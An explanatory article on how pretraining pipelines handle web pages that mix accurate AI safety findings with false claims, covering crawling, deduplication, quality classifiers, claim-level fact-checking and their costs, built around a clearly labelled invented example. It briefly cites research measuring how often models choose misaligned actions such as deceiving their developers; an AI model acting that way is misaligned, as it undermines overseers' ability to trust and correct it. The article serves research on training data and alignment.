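# Filtering pretraining text that mixes accurate AI safety content with false claims

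## Mixed documents and how web text becomes training data

Large language models learn most of what they know from text that developers collect on the public web. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a collection that can contain trillions of tokens. Nobody could read that much text, so developers use automatic filters to discard most of what they collect and to set how often the rest appears in training.

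Part of the collection is AI discourse, meaning text about AI systems, such as research papers, news, forum posts and fiction. Some of it concerns AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some AI safety pages are mixed documents, meaning training documents that contain both accurate and false statements about the same subject. Removing a mixed document keeps the model from training on its errors but also removes the accurate findings.

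The page below is an invention, for illustration only.

> Researchers cut a model's misalignment rate from 45% to 9% by adding documents about well-behaved AI to its training data. Filtering out discussion of AI had the same effect. The matter is settled, and laboratories should delete all discussion of AI risk.

A misalignment rate is the share of test questions on which a model picks an action that testers labelled misaligned, such as deceiving its developers. The opening sentence is correct. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reported both figures in *Alignment Pretraining*, for models that they pretrained from scratch. The sentence about filtering is false, because filtering reduced the rate only to 31% in the same experiment. The recommendation is a contested claim, meaning that informed people disagree about it and the evidence does not settle it. Tice and colleagues favour adding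 good examples over removing bad ones, but they also think developers may still need to filter particular material, such as detailed accounts of how to monitor a model's reasoning. The recommendation also depends partly on the false sentence, and if the page gave the correct figure of 31%, readers would have much less reason to prefer deletion.

### From crawl to model

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it reaches. Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation whose October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Some developers also run their own crawlers. According to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), the company's ClaudeBot respects paywalls, passwords and, where appropriate, site owners' instructions for crawlers. Crawlers collect the pages they can access, whether or not those pages are accurate, so a crawler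 that stops at paywalls will miss a careful paper behind one and collect a free summary of it, errors included.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the next steps in unusual detail, since the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code behind its Olmo 3 models. Its counts show how little web text remains after those steps.

| After this step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
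| Crawling | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Rule-based filters apply fixed tests to the surface features of a page. The Olmo 3 filters removed pages with heavy internal repetition, common spam phrases or non-English text, and the invented page would pass all of these tests.

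Deduplication finds identical pages by matching hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the text, and uses a looser comparison to find pages that differ only in details such as a header or footer. From each cluster of near-copies, Ettinger and colleagues kept the page with the latest crawl date. That rule could favour a corrected page over its original, but it could also favour a stale copy on another site, which may have the latest date because a crawl date records when a program fetched a page, not when anyone last checked it. Deduplication also does not remove paraphrases, so if ten writers each put the false sentence about filtering in their own words, all ten documents remain. Developers deduplicate at different stages. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) starts with exact deduplication, which shrank 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies a blocklist of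 spam and adult sites.

The next step is quality scoring. A small model called a quality classifier scores documents so that developers can drop the low scorers or sample them less often. The Olmo 3 team sorted its pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a coarser scheme for Marin, another open project, with 40 topics and five quality bands.

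The next step, mixing, sets how much of each of those groups goes into the final collection. Both teams trained many small models on different mixtures (just over 1,000 training runs, in Marin's case) and used the results to predict which proportions would give the best benchmark performance. The Olmo 3 mixture has a far larger share of science, technology and software text than the raw web. Developers can also upsample documents of one kind, adding or repeating them so that they form a larger share of the training data. One example schedule from Ettinger and colleagues drops the bottom 40% of pages by quality score and includes the top 5% seven times. A polished version of the invented page could therefore enter training several times. The small trial models would be unlikely to reveal the problem, since a wrong figure about one filtering experiment would hardly change a general benchmark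 score.

None of these steps compares a claim with the evidence for it. Commercial developers publish less about their methods. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among several filtering methods, which may or may not include an accuracy check. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety filtering for duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit content. It leaves detection of individual harms to future work.

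Pretraining then runs on the finished mixture, which for Olmo 3 meant up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining follows, a shorter stage at the end of base-model training that uses more selected data, 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's case. (*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition.) Some web pages return in this stage after stricter quality filtering, and some web text returns in altered form. The Olmo 3 team had language models rewrite Reddit threads as multiple-choice questions and write comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. Similar treatment of the invented page could produce a quiz question with the wrong answer marked correct, without the surrounding text that might have made a reader doubt it.

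Post-training turns the base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards successful responses. They create most of this data specifically for post-training, so web text filtering happens almost entirely before this stage.

### Five kinds of mixed document

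The simplest mixed document is an accurate page with an error in it. Even good reference works contain many such pages. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia contradict something else in Wikipedia, based on 23 conflicts that human checkers confirmed in a sample of 700 facts. If the conflicts fell at random, an article with 30 facts would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but a rule that dropped every page with a suspect sentence would still discard much of the best text available. The natural remedy is token-level filtering, which removes or ignores chosen words within a document and keeps the rest.

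*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) is the nearest published test of a mixed document. It examines a false story about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson, but police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged over alleged deliberately lit fires. The researchers wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately, then continued training an existing model on them. When the passages paired the correct number, 24, with the false wording "arrests for arson", 7 of 12 answers repeated the arrest claim. When the number was also false, 8 of 12 did. When the wording was correct, none did, whichever number the passages gave. Correcting the number alone therefore made almost no difference to how often the model repeated the arrest claim. The study tested only one model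 and one story, and the false passages were introduced after pretraining, not during it, but the result is evidence against expecting the true parts of a page to cancel out the false ones.

A page that quotes a myth to correct it contains the same false words as a page that spreads the myth. Philosophers call this the difference between using a statement and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues that automatic detectors of misinformation and hate speech confuse the two and flag rebuttals. Similarly, a search for the false claim would flag a page that reads, "Some blogs claim that filtering matched the 9% result; in fact it reached 31%," even though that page would be among the most useful on the subject. Such a page should probably stay whole, since token-level filtering would remove the false statement and the correction makes little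 sense without it.

When a page states a contested claim as fact, a fact-checker can mark only the certainty as false. The invented page's recommendation may be good or bad advice, but "the matter is settled" is untrue. If developers delete the claim, they take a side in a live dispute, but keeping it unchanged risks damaging the model's calibration, which is how well its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. Gentler options include attributing the claim to the people who hold it and ensuring the collection also contains the opposing arguments.

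Some false claims were true when they were written. The Wikipedia text in the Olmo 3 data dates from March 2023, more than two years before the models came out, which is a long time in a field that changes as fast as AI. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive. The models favoured the former holder in slightly more than half of the cases. Where a model could produce the newer name but favoured the older one, adding a date at the start of the question brought out the newer name 61–81% of the time. This suggests keeping old pages and attaching their dates, but the study put dates in the questions, not in the training text, and its results for office-holders may not apply to research findings.

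Fiction or a hypothetical can also sit beside real findings. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, describes a future with invented systems such as "Agent-4". A blog post that placed passages from it next to real test results would be a mixed document even though nobody had asserted anything false. Models do learn the content of fiction. *FictionalQA* (2025) found that training on documents about invented events improved models' predictions of the answers to questions about those events, while training on ordinary web text did not. The fictional framing needs protecting because ordinary processing can remove it. Tice and colleagues pretrained their models with a context window of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words. At that length, a model training on the later pages of a long story would not see a notice at the top.

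### What to flag, what to do with it and what to measure

The filter's designer must first choose what unit of text to evaluate. A single score for the invented page cannot separate its correct sentence from its false one. Checking each claim separately is better, but it can still miss misleading text. *RCMN* (2026), a study of 2,216 public claims, found such varied ways of misleading people that knowing whether a claim was true was not enough to tell whether it was misleading. If the false sentence were removed from the invented page, the one remaining statistic would be accurate, but the page would still present a disputed policy as settled and would now omit the filtering result altogether.

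Besides keeping or dropping a mixed page, a developer can sample it less often, filter it at the token level, rewrite the false sentence, attach a warning or a date, or leave the page alone and add accurate documents on the same question. In the experiments in *Rewriting History* (2025), removing documents relevant to a fact from the pretraining data generally suppressed learning of the fact but did not always prevent it. Removing one page may achieve very little if the false claim circulates widely, as "filtering works just as well" might.

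Tests of the trained model have to cover what it knows, how confident it is on contested claims, and how it describes itself and acts as an AI, so a short quiz is not enough. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the original bushfire posts, 15 of 36 answers contained the claim of arson arrests, but only 7 of those 15 included the figure of 183. A test that searched for the number would have missed the other 8. Similarly, a model might lose the invented page's figures but keep the idea that deletion works as well as addition.

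The comparison also needs a control model that received the same amount of accurate text. In another of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a model trained on false statements about capital cities fell 4.39 points on a broad knowledge test. A control model trained on true statements about the same cities fell only 0.31 points less. Without the control, a developer would have blamed the false claims for damage that came from the extra training.

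Full tests of this kind are rare because they cost so much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Each model in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, and the team could not afford to repeat its runs with different random seeds. Researchers therefore often use cheaper substitutes. One is synthetic document finetuning, further training on generated documents that are all written as if a chosen claim were true. Another is training data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training examples caused a given output. No published experiment seems to have pretrained a model from scratch on AI safety pages that mix true and false claims, so a developer deciding what to do with the invented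 page has to reason from experiments on other subjects, other kinds of document or later stages of training.

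## What quality classifiers reward and why errors get through

A quality classifier learns from labelled examples, so its scores depend on what the labels measure. Labelling for accuracy would take a lot of work, because somebody would have to check the claims on hundreds of thousands of pages. The classifiers behind two widely used open datasets were trained on labels that were easier to produce. The FineWeb-Edu classifier predicts how highly a language model would rate a page for teaching schoolchildren. The DCLM classifier predicts whether a page resembles chatbot training data and popular explanations from Reddit.

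### FineWeb-Edu and the invented page

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the company Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text. The team had Meta's language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Grading every page this way would have cost far too much, so the team trained a small model on 410,000 of the grades and kept the other 50,000 for testing. The small model consists of an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a linear regression that predicts the grade from those numbers. The team rounded each prediction to a whole number and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. According to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's own write-up, this removed 92% of the dataset and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

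On the test pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82% at identifying pages that Llama had given at least 3. F1 combines the share of the classifier's selections that Llama had scored that high with the share of Llama's high-scoring pages that the classifier found. The 82% therefore measures how closely the small model copies the large one, and it could be just as high if Llama had overlooked every factual error.

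The filter does improve models. In the team's comparison, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of the same amount of unfiltered FineWeb raised a model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the instructions that Llama received. A page earns one point for each of the five criteria it meets. The table shows the results of applying shortened versions of these criteria by hand to the invented page about filtering, with and without its false sentence.

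| Point | What earns it | With the false sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Some educational content, even if superficial or disorganised | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Coherent, and introduces key concepts from school curricula | No | No |
| 4 | Resembles a textbook chapter, at grade-school level or below | No | No |
| 5 | Outstanding material for teaching young children | No | No |
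| Total | | 2 | 2 |

A strict grader might withhold the second point, but it would do so for both versions because none of the criteria mentions accuracy. FineWeb-Edu would probably drop both versions, though a larger release of the dataset, with 5.4 trillion tokens and a threshold of 2, would probably keep them.

Llama might still give a page a lower score for an error it could detect, since an obvious mistake makes a page less suitable for teaching. It could not have detected this one, because Llama 3 came out in 2024 and Tice and colleagues published the 31% result in 2026. The same problem affects any finding too recent to be in the model's training data, including many in AI safety.

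The invented page fails mainly because it is short and explains nothing. If its author expanded it into a clear beginner's guide, with a definition of misalignment and a worked example, it could earn the third point even with the false sentence left in. The original research paper might score worse, because the criteria penalise concepts too advanced for schoolchildren. The FineWeb team aimed the instructions at school level to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages such as paper abstracts. Some research papers still remain in FineWeb-Edu, and in the team's tests, models trained on it tended to predict academic text better than models trained on FineWeb.

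### DCLM and the words on the page

*DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced the DCLM classifier, which uses fastText, a program that classifies text quickly. The team trained it on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. The negatives were random web pages. Half of the positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training assistants. The other half were questions from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each joined to its highest-voted answer. The classifier uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words to estimate the probability that a page belongs with the positives. The team kept the top 10% of pages.

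Nothing in this training contrasts true statements with false ones. Reddit votes show which answers readers liked, so a wrong answer that readers found clear and convincing can be a positive example. Many of the random web pages among the negatives must be accurate. The difference would also be hard to learn from word counts. If an editor changed the invented page's false sentence to "Filtering out discussion of AI cut it only to 31%," most of the page's words and word pairs would stay the same, so the score would probably barely change.

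The classifier responds to format. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the positive examples are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, and that few read like an encyclopedia or a book. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that many pages to which a classifier of this kind gave a 0% chance of being high quality were well written and informative. It suggests that the classifier had learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality. A careful news report on the filtering experiment could therefore score below a chatty question-and-answer page that misstates the result.

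The DCLM team chose these positives because they produced the best model. With Wikipedia as the positive set, the trained model averaged 35.7 on 22 benchmark tasks, and with the OpenHermes and Reddit mixture it averaged 41.0. The team also tried PageRank, a rough measure of reputation that ranks websites by the links that point to them. They divided pages into five groups by PageRank and trained models on each group, but none did better than a model trained on a random sample of all the pages.

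Human judgement did not help much either. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors rated about 500 pages for their usefulness in training. The filter that agreed with them most closely produced a model that scored about 28.5 on the benchmark tasks, while several fastText filters that agreed with them less produced models that scored above 31. The rating instructions covered usefulness and harmful content but not fact-checking, so this experiment does not show whether accuracy ratings would have made a better filter.

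### Combining classifiers

*SmolLM2* (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu gave better results on exam-style benchmarks and DCLM on common-sense ones, and it used a 60/40 mixture of the two. Other developers combine the classifiers themselves. For *Nemotron-CC*, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) used the DCLM classifier and two new ones built like FineWeb-Edu's, with grades from two other language models. Each classifier ranked all the pages and sorted them into 20 bins of about 5% each. A page's final bin was the highest that any of the three gave it.

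This rule keeps good pages that one classifier scores too low, but it also means that a page with an error needs a high score from only one of the three classifiers. The combined top bin held 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests that the classifiers often gave their highest scores to different pages.

*GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) combined two fastText classifiers with topic labels, a readability formula and other tests. The formula adds the number of words to the number of words with three characters or fewer, then divides by the number of sentences, and lower scores mean easier reading. The invented page scores 20.7. Correcting the sentence about the 31% figure raises the score to 21.7, so by this measure the correction makes the page slightly harder to read. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it illustrates why adding filters does not necessarily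 add a check on facts.

### The same facts in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much style affects classifier scores. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep all the facts, add none and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each document with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two that Nvidia had built in the same way.

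| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nvidia, Mixtral grades | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nvidia, Nemotron grades | 1.18 | 1.59 |

Some individual changes were much larger. The score for a customer's notes on chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would qualify the notes for FineWeb-Edu. In a separate test of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas.

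The paper is inconsistent about how many documents crossed the threshold of 3. According to the abstract, FineWeb-Edu would reverse its decision on about 7% of documents, but the figures in the body are 6% for FineWeb-Edu, 5% for the classifier with Nemotron grades and over 7% for the one with Mixtral grades. The results table contains only mean scores, so readers can't use it to check which figure is right. Even 5% is a lot for this kind of filter, because FineWeb-Edu normally keeps only about 8% of the text.

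The researchers also asked master's students to grade 100 documents by the same educational criteria, with three students per document. Their grades averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a newer version of the model that graded pages for FineWeb-Edu. This suggests that part of the problem is in the grades the small classifiers learn to copy. However, the researchers picked documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary web pages.

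The experiment changed style and tried to hold facts constant, though in one published example the rewriting model added a closing sentence recommending a lesson plan to teachers. It shows that presentation alone can get a page through the filter. It did not test changing the facts while keeping the style the same, so the claim that false statements would leave the score almost unchanged is an inference from how developers label the training examples. Because the classifiers are public, it would be easy to test this directly by replacing one claim in each of several accurate pages with a false one of similar length and wording, then comparing the scores.

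Good presentation has also become easy to produce. Hugging Face counted words and phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", in successive web crawls and found a steep increase after the chatbot's release. If language models polish more of the web, neat layout and fluent prose will be weaker evidence of an author's care.

Some developers now use language models to rewrite pages before training on them. Su and colleagues had a model rewrite their lowest-scoring pages in Wikipedia style and turn their highest-scoring pages into question-and-answer pairs, summaries and lists of facts. They report that rewriting the low-scoring pages reduced errors. But they used the model to change the form of the text, without drawing on its own knowledge, and for the high-scoring pages they told it to preserve facts and details such as numbers. A model that followed those instructions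 would keep the invented page's false sentence in every new version.

### What the filters select

Developers often describe this kind of filtering as a search for web pages that resemble a high-quality reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this description is wrong, at least for filters that learn to separate a reference set from ordinary web text, as DCLM's does. An ideal classifier of this type gives a page the score

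score = R / (R + W)

where R is the probability of finding such a page in the reference set and W is the probability of finding it on the web. The ranking depends on the ratio of R to W. Suppose one type of page makes up 20 in every million reference documents and 10 in every million web pages. Its score is 20/30, or 0.67. Another type makes up only 10 in a million reference documents but 1 in a million web pages, and it scores 10/11, or 0.91. The filter prefers the second type even though it is less typical of the reference set, because it is so unlike the rest of the web.

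The researchers confirmed the effect by training models on filtered data. As they made the filters stricter, benchmark scores generally rose, but for most reference sets the models eventually got worse at predicting the reference text. In another experiment, they built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on web text filtered against it reached 53.8%.

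The researchers also applied a stricter test of whether the scores track quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, they argue, a model trained on the clean one should sometimes handle the dirty one better than a model trained on the dirty one. They found this pattern when they damaged text by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they compared the levels of a quality filter. They concluded that the filter captures something close to similarity in style or subject, and that developers should see it only as a way to match the training data to benchmarks.

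The formula also implies that such a filter could penalise a false claim only if the claim is rarer in the reference set, relative to the web, than the true version, and the classifier has features that can tell the two apart. Crude falsehoods may often meet both conditions. Claims of miracle cures, for example, tend to appear on badly written sales pages, so a quality filter probably removes many of them. An error like "Filtering had the same effect" is harder to catch, because a well-informed person could write it by mistake in an otherwise good article. Quality filtering may therefore lower the overall rate of false claims while leaving most of the errors in mixed documents, though none of these studies measured either effect.

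### Classifiers that grade accuracy

Some developers do include accuracy in their quality criteria. For Gaperon, a family of French and English models from the French research institute Inria, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality. The instructions listed six criteria, which followed those of an earlier Nvidia classifier: content accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar and language, depth of information, and overall usefulness. The team then trained a small classifier to predict the label.

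The classifier's F1 score was 75.11%. In a test on 10,000 documents, it labelled 2,630 as high quality. Llama had labelled 1,930 of these high, 623 medium and 77 low. About a quarter of the classifier's "high" labels therefore differed from Llama's, mostly on documents Llama had labelled medium.

These figures measure agreement with Llama's overall label, so they do not show how often the classifier catches a false statement. That label combines accuracy with other qualities, so a page that is clear, coherent, grammatical, detailed and useful could earn a high label despite one factual error. Llama had no outside evidence to check claims against, and the accuracy criterion refers to the use of credible sources, which a page can imitate. Adding a link to the paper by Tice and colleagues would make the invented page look more credible without making it more accurate.

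Filtering by these criteria had mixed results. In a trial with small models, the top 10% of English pages by score did about as well as FineWeb-Edu on five benchmarks. The full Gaperon models wrote more fluent and coherent text than comparable models, as judged by another language model, but had lower benchmark scores than most. Godey and colleagues also found that the usual quality filters tend to score pages containing leaked benchmark questions very highly, which may explain part of the advantage of models trained on data selected by those filters. A developer who picks filters by benchmark score alone could easily reject one that improved accuracy.

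The Gaperon method would be more useful for mixed documents if it graded accuracy separately and the grader had reliable sources to consult. Developers can also train classifiers to find specific content, such as a known false claim, instead of grading the whole page.

### Errors beyond the first 512 tokens

Many classifiers score a page using only its opening text. The embedding model behind FineWeb-Edu and the two similar Nvidia classifiers has a context window of 512 tokens, or a little under 400 words. Godey and colleagues cut pages to the same length before scoring them. Text after that point doesn't affect the score, but if the page passes, all of it goes into the training data.

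Figures in *DataComp-LM* give an idea of how much text this leaves out. In a sample of 386 million web pages, the median length was 451 tokens and the mean was 883. Half of the pages would therefore fit in the window. The rest include some very long ones, however, and they hold most of the text. A classifier that read at most 512 tokens per page would read no more than about 480 tokens on average, so at least 45% of the text would go unread. (Models divide text into tokens in slightly different ways, so this is approximate.)

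The classifier's window would include a false sentence in the second paragraph of a long article but not the same sentence in the twentieth. On a forum page, the window might cover only a careful opening post and none of the mistaken comments below it. Corrections can fall outside the window too. A page might open with a popular myth and refute it 600 words later, or withdraw its main claim in a note at the bottom.

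The DCLM classifier has no such window and counts words from the whole page, but one false sentence contributes few of the words in a long article. Developers could split long pages into passages and score each one, but this would take more compute, and scoring FineWeb with a 512-token window already took 6,000 hours on high-end chips. Passage scores would show where the writing gets worse, but a well-written false passage would still score well.

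### From cut-offs to quality bands

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM use their scores to either keep or drop each page. Many newer projects sort pages into bands and decide how often to sample from each, as the Olmo 3 team did with its 20 quality tiers. Su and colleagues grouped their 20 bins into five bands after testing each bin on a partly trained model. For each test, they continued the model's training on a mixture with 34% of its weight on pages from that bin, then compared average scores on nine tasks. Their bands therefore reflect a page's effect on benchmark scores more directly than a classifier score does.

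Marin, the project that Held describes, combines its quality bands and topics into 200 groups. In August, Marin (2026) released a scorer that produces a single quality number from a page's text and embedding. The project sets the boundaries between bands separately for code, prose, mathematics and other kinds of content. Held's reason for keeping some low-quality text is that much of the text a model processes in use will also be messy. *Nemotron-H* (2025), which describes another family of Nvidia models, used finer categories, such as highly educational biology at undergraduate level. It found that giving more weight to highly educational high-school and undergraduate pages in important subjects helped most.

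If developers use quality bands instead of a cut-off, an accurate page with poor formatting may still appear in training occasionally. But when they repeat the top band, as in the Olmo 3 example, a small change in score can greatly change how often a page appears. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) repeats the high-quality band of a later Nemotron-CC release three times and gives the medium band a weight of zero. Under that scheme, if a Wikipedia-style rewrite raised the invented page from medium to high, the model would train on its false sentence three times instead of never.

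A developer who already samples pages by topic and quality band could also sample by accuracy. The developer could then include a well-written page with a known error once instead of three times, or hold it back until it is corrected. The developer would need test questions about the disputed facts to decide how much weight to give such pages.

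## Finding the false claims and choosing what to remove

Before a developer can sample pages by accuracy or edit them, someone has to identify their false statements. This involves splitting each page into claims, checking each claim against sources, labeling it, and recording whether the page presents it as true or false.

### Labelling the claims on a page

Fact-checking systems commonly split a text into atomic claims, each small enough to check separately, according to *PremiseCheck* (2026), a paper on automatic checks of peer reviews. Each claim has to make sense alone. Nobody can check "Filtering out discussion of AI had the same effect" without knowing which effect it refers to, so the splitter has to name the effect. The table splits the invented page about filtering in this way. Its last row comes from the page that quotes the same false claim to correct it.

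| Text on the page | Claim to check | Label | The page |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Researchers cut a model's misalignment rate from 45% to 9%..." | Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9% | True | Asserts it |
| "Filtering out discussion of AI had the same effect" | Filtering out discussion of AI cut the rate from 45% to 9% | False | Asserts it |
| "The matter is settled" | The evidence settles what developers should do | False | Asserts it |
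| "laboratories should delete all discussion of AI risk" | Developers should delete all discussion of AI risk | Contested | Asserts it |
| "Some blogs claim that filtering matched the 9% result; in fact it reached 31%" | Filtering cut the rate to 9% | False | Rejects it |

A poor splitter could shorten the last text to "Filtering matched the 9% result" and make the correction look like the error. *CREDENCE* (2026) presents a claim-splitting method that requires the splitter to keep names and reporting verbs such as "claim" to make checking more reliable. It also reports evidence that splitting too finely adds noise.

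Many automatic checkers use only three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. A data filter also needs to identify contested claims and outdated ones. A contested claim may have plenty of evidence on both sides, whereas "not enough information" may only mean that the checker searched in the wrong place. A checker can recognise an outdated claim only if it has the page's date.

Professional fact-checkers draw even finer distinctions. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a set of 200 claims for which fact-checking organisations used 23 different verdicts. When these verdicts were grouped into three classes, 46.5% of claims were false, 44% true and 9.5% a mixture. The claims averaged only 17 words, so even a single sentence can need splitting.

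After checking the parts of a claim, most systems combine the labels into one verdict. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a claim counts as supported only if all its parts are. *CREDENCE* describes a similar rule in one place and a majority vote in another. Neither rule works well for documents that mix true and false claims. A page with 29 true claims and one false one fails under the strict rule and passes under the majority vote, and in both cases the developer can't tell from the verdict which claim was false. A data filter should therefore store each claim's label and its position on the page.

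### What automatic checking can do and what it costs

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, estimated the cost of automatic fact-checking as part of a study of misinformation written by language models. Their checker, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that ran its own web searches, cost an average of 17.86 US cents per article. Of that, 11.46 cents went on searches at 2.5 cents each, or four to five searches per article. By comparison, in the set of 200 professionally checked claims, the fact-checkers cited a median of six articles per claim.

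The agent marked about 96% of the claims in genuine source articles as supported. The other 4% could include real errors, mistakes by the agent and true claims for which it found no evidence. If unsupported claims fell at random, a filter that dropped every page with an unsupported claim would discard about seven in ten 30-claim pages as good as those articles (1 − 0.96^30). A more lenient filter could let misleading pages through, since the agent still marked 83% of the claims in one group of deliberately misleading rewrites as supported.

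The agent also had access only to public information. It could not settle claims that required an expert or unpublished data. AI safety pages contain many such claims, including ones about a company's internal tests or an unreleased model.

Nobody is likely to run such an agent on a whole pretraining collection. The Marin collection that Held described had 16.38 billion documents after deduplication, and checking them at 17.86 cents each would cost about $2.9 billion. A small model that reads each page once is far cheaper. In *Pulpie*, Minhas and Nigam (2026) put the cost of running their 210-million-parameter model over a billion pages at $7,900, or about $129,000 for the Marin collection. Their model separates a page's main text from menus and advertisements and does no fact-checking, so the figure is only the cost of one pass by a small model.

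Checking pages on only one subject would cost much less. Running the agent on a million AI safety pages would cost about $179,000. Nearly two-thirds of that is the search fee, which a developer with its own index of research papers might largely avoid.

Using smaller models as checkers can reduce the compute further. *PremiseCheck* points out that splitting a text into claims multiplies the calls to a large model if that model has to reread the source for every claim. In its system, a large model writes out the statements to check, and only a smaller model reads the source paper. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* uses a specialised checker with 7 billion parameters. These smaller checkers compare a claim with a source they are given, so finding the right source is a separate task.

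Another option is a cascade, in which a small model handles the easy cases and passes the rest to a large one. *Towards Online Adaptive LLM-based Semantic Filtering* (2026) explains how to set one up. The small model scores every document, and the developer uses a test sample to choose a lower and an upper limit. Documents below the lower limit count as negative, those above the upper limit count as positive, and those in between go to the large model. For factual errors, the middle group could be very large, since a small model without access to the evidence has little basis for a confident score.

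False claims also recur across pages. If a hundred pages state that filtering worked as well as adding good documents, a developer can check the claim once, store the verdict with its evidence, and search the collection for paraphrases. The work of checking then grows with the number of different claims instead of the number of pages. The developer can use the record of each page's stance to separate rebuttals from pages that repeat the error.

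### A hypothetical million pages

A detector that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the pages it flags. Suppose that 2% of a million pages are mixed documents, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 67,000 pages, 49,000 of them wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pages | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
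| Other pages | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged pages (18,000 of 67,000) are mixed. The detector rarely flags other pages by mistake, but there are 49 times as many of them as mixed pages. A developer who dropped every flagged page would remove nearly three sound pages for each mixed one.

The result depends heavily on how common mixed pages are. If they made up 20% of the collection, about 82% of the pages flagged by the same detector would be mixed. A developer should therefore measure the share of mixed pages in a random sample of the pages to be filtered, rather than use a figure from another subject. Reducing wrong flags also helps a great deal. If 2% of pages were mixed, lowering the wrong-flag rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct flags to about 65%.

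A second check is affordable because it covers only the flagged pages. Running an agent on 67,000 pages would cost about $12,000 at the price Huang and colleagues estimated. If the agent confirmed 90% of the mixed pages and cleared 90% of the others, 21,100 pages would remain flagged, 77% of them mixed. The two checks together would catch 81% of all mixed pages, compared with 90% for the first check alone.

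That calculation assumes that the two checkers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. Both could mistake a rebuttal, or a finding too new to be in either model's training data, for a false claim. A filter may therefore wrongly remove some of the most current and careful pages.

### What each treatment loses

Once a checker finds an error, the developer has to decide what to do with the page. For example, a page of 1,000 tokens might contain one false sentence of 30 tokens and be correct otherwise.

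| Treatment | Correct tokens lost | What happens to the 30 false tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the page | 0 | The model learns to predict them |
| Drop the page | 970 | They are gone |
| Delete the false span | 0 | They are gone |
| Keep the span as context only | 0 | The model reads them but does not learn to predict them |
| Correct the span | 0 | Accurate text replaces them |
| Rewrite the whole page | 0 to 970, depending on the rewriter | Accurate text replaces them, if the rewriter knows the facts |
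| Add accurate pages | 0 | The model learns to predict them, and also sees the correction elsewhere |

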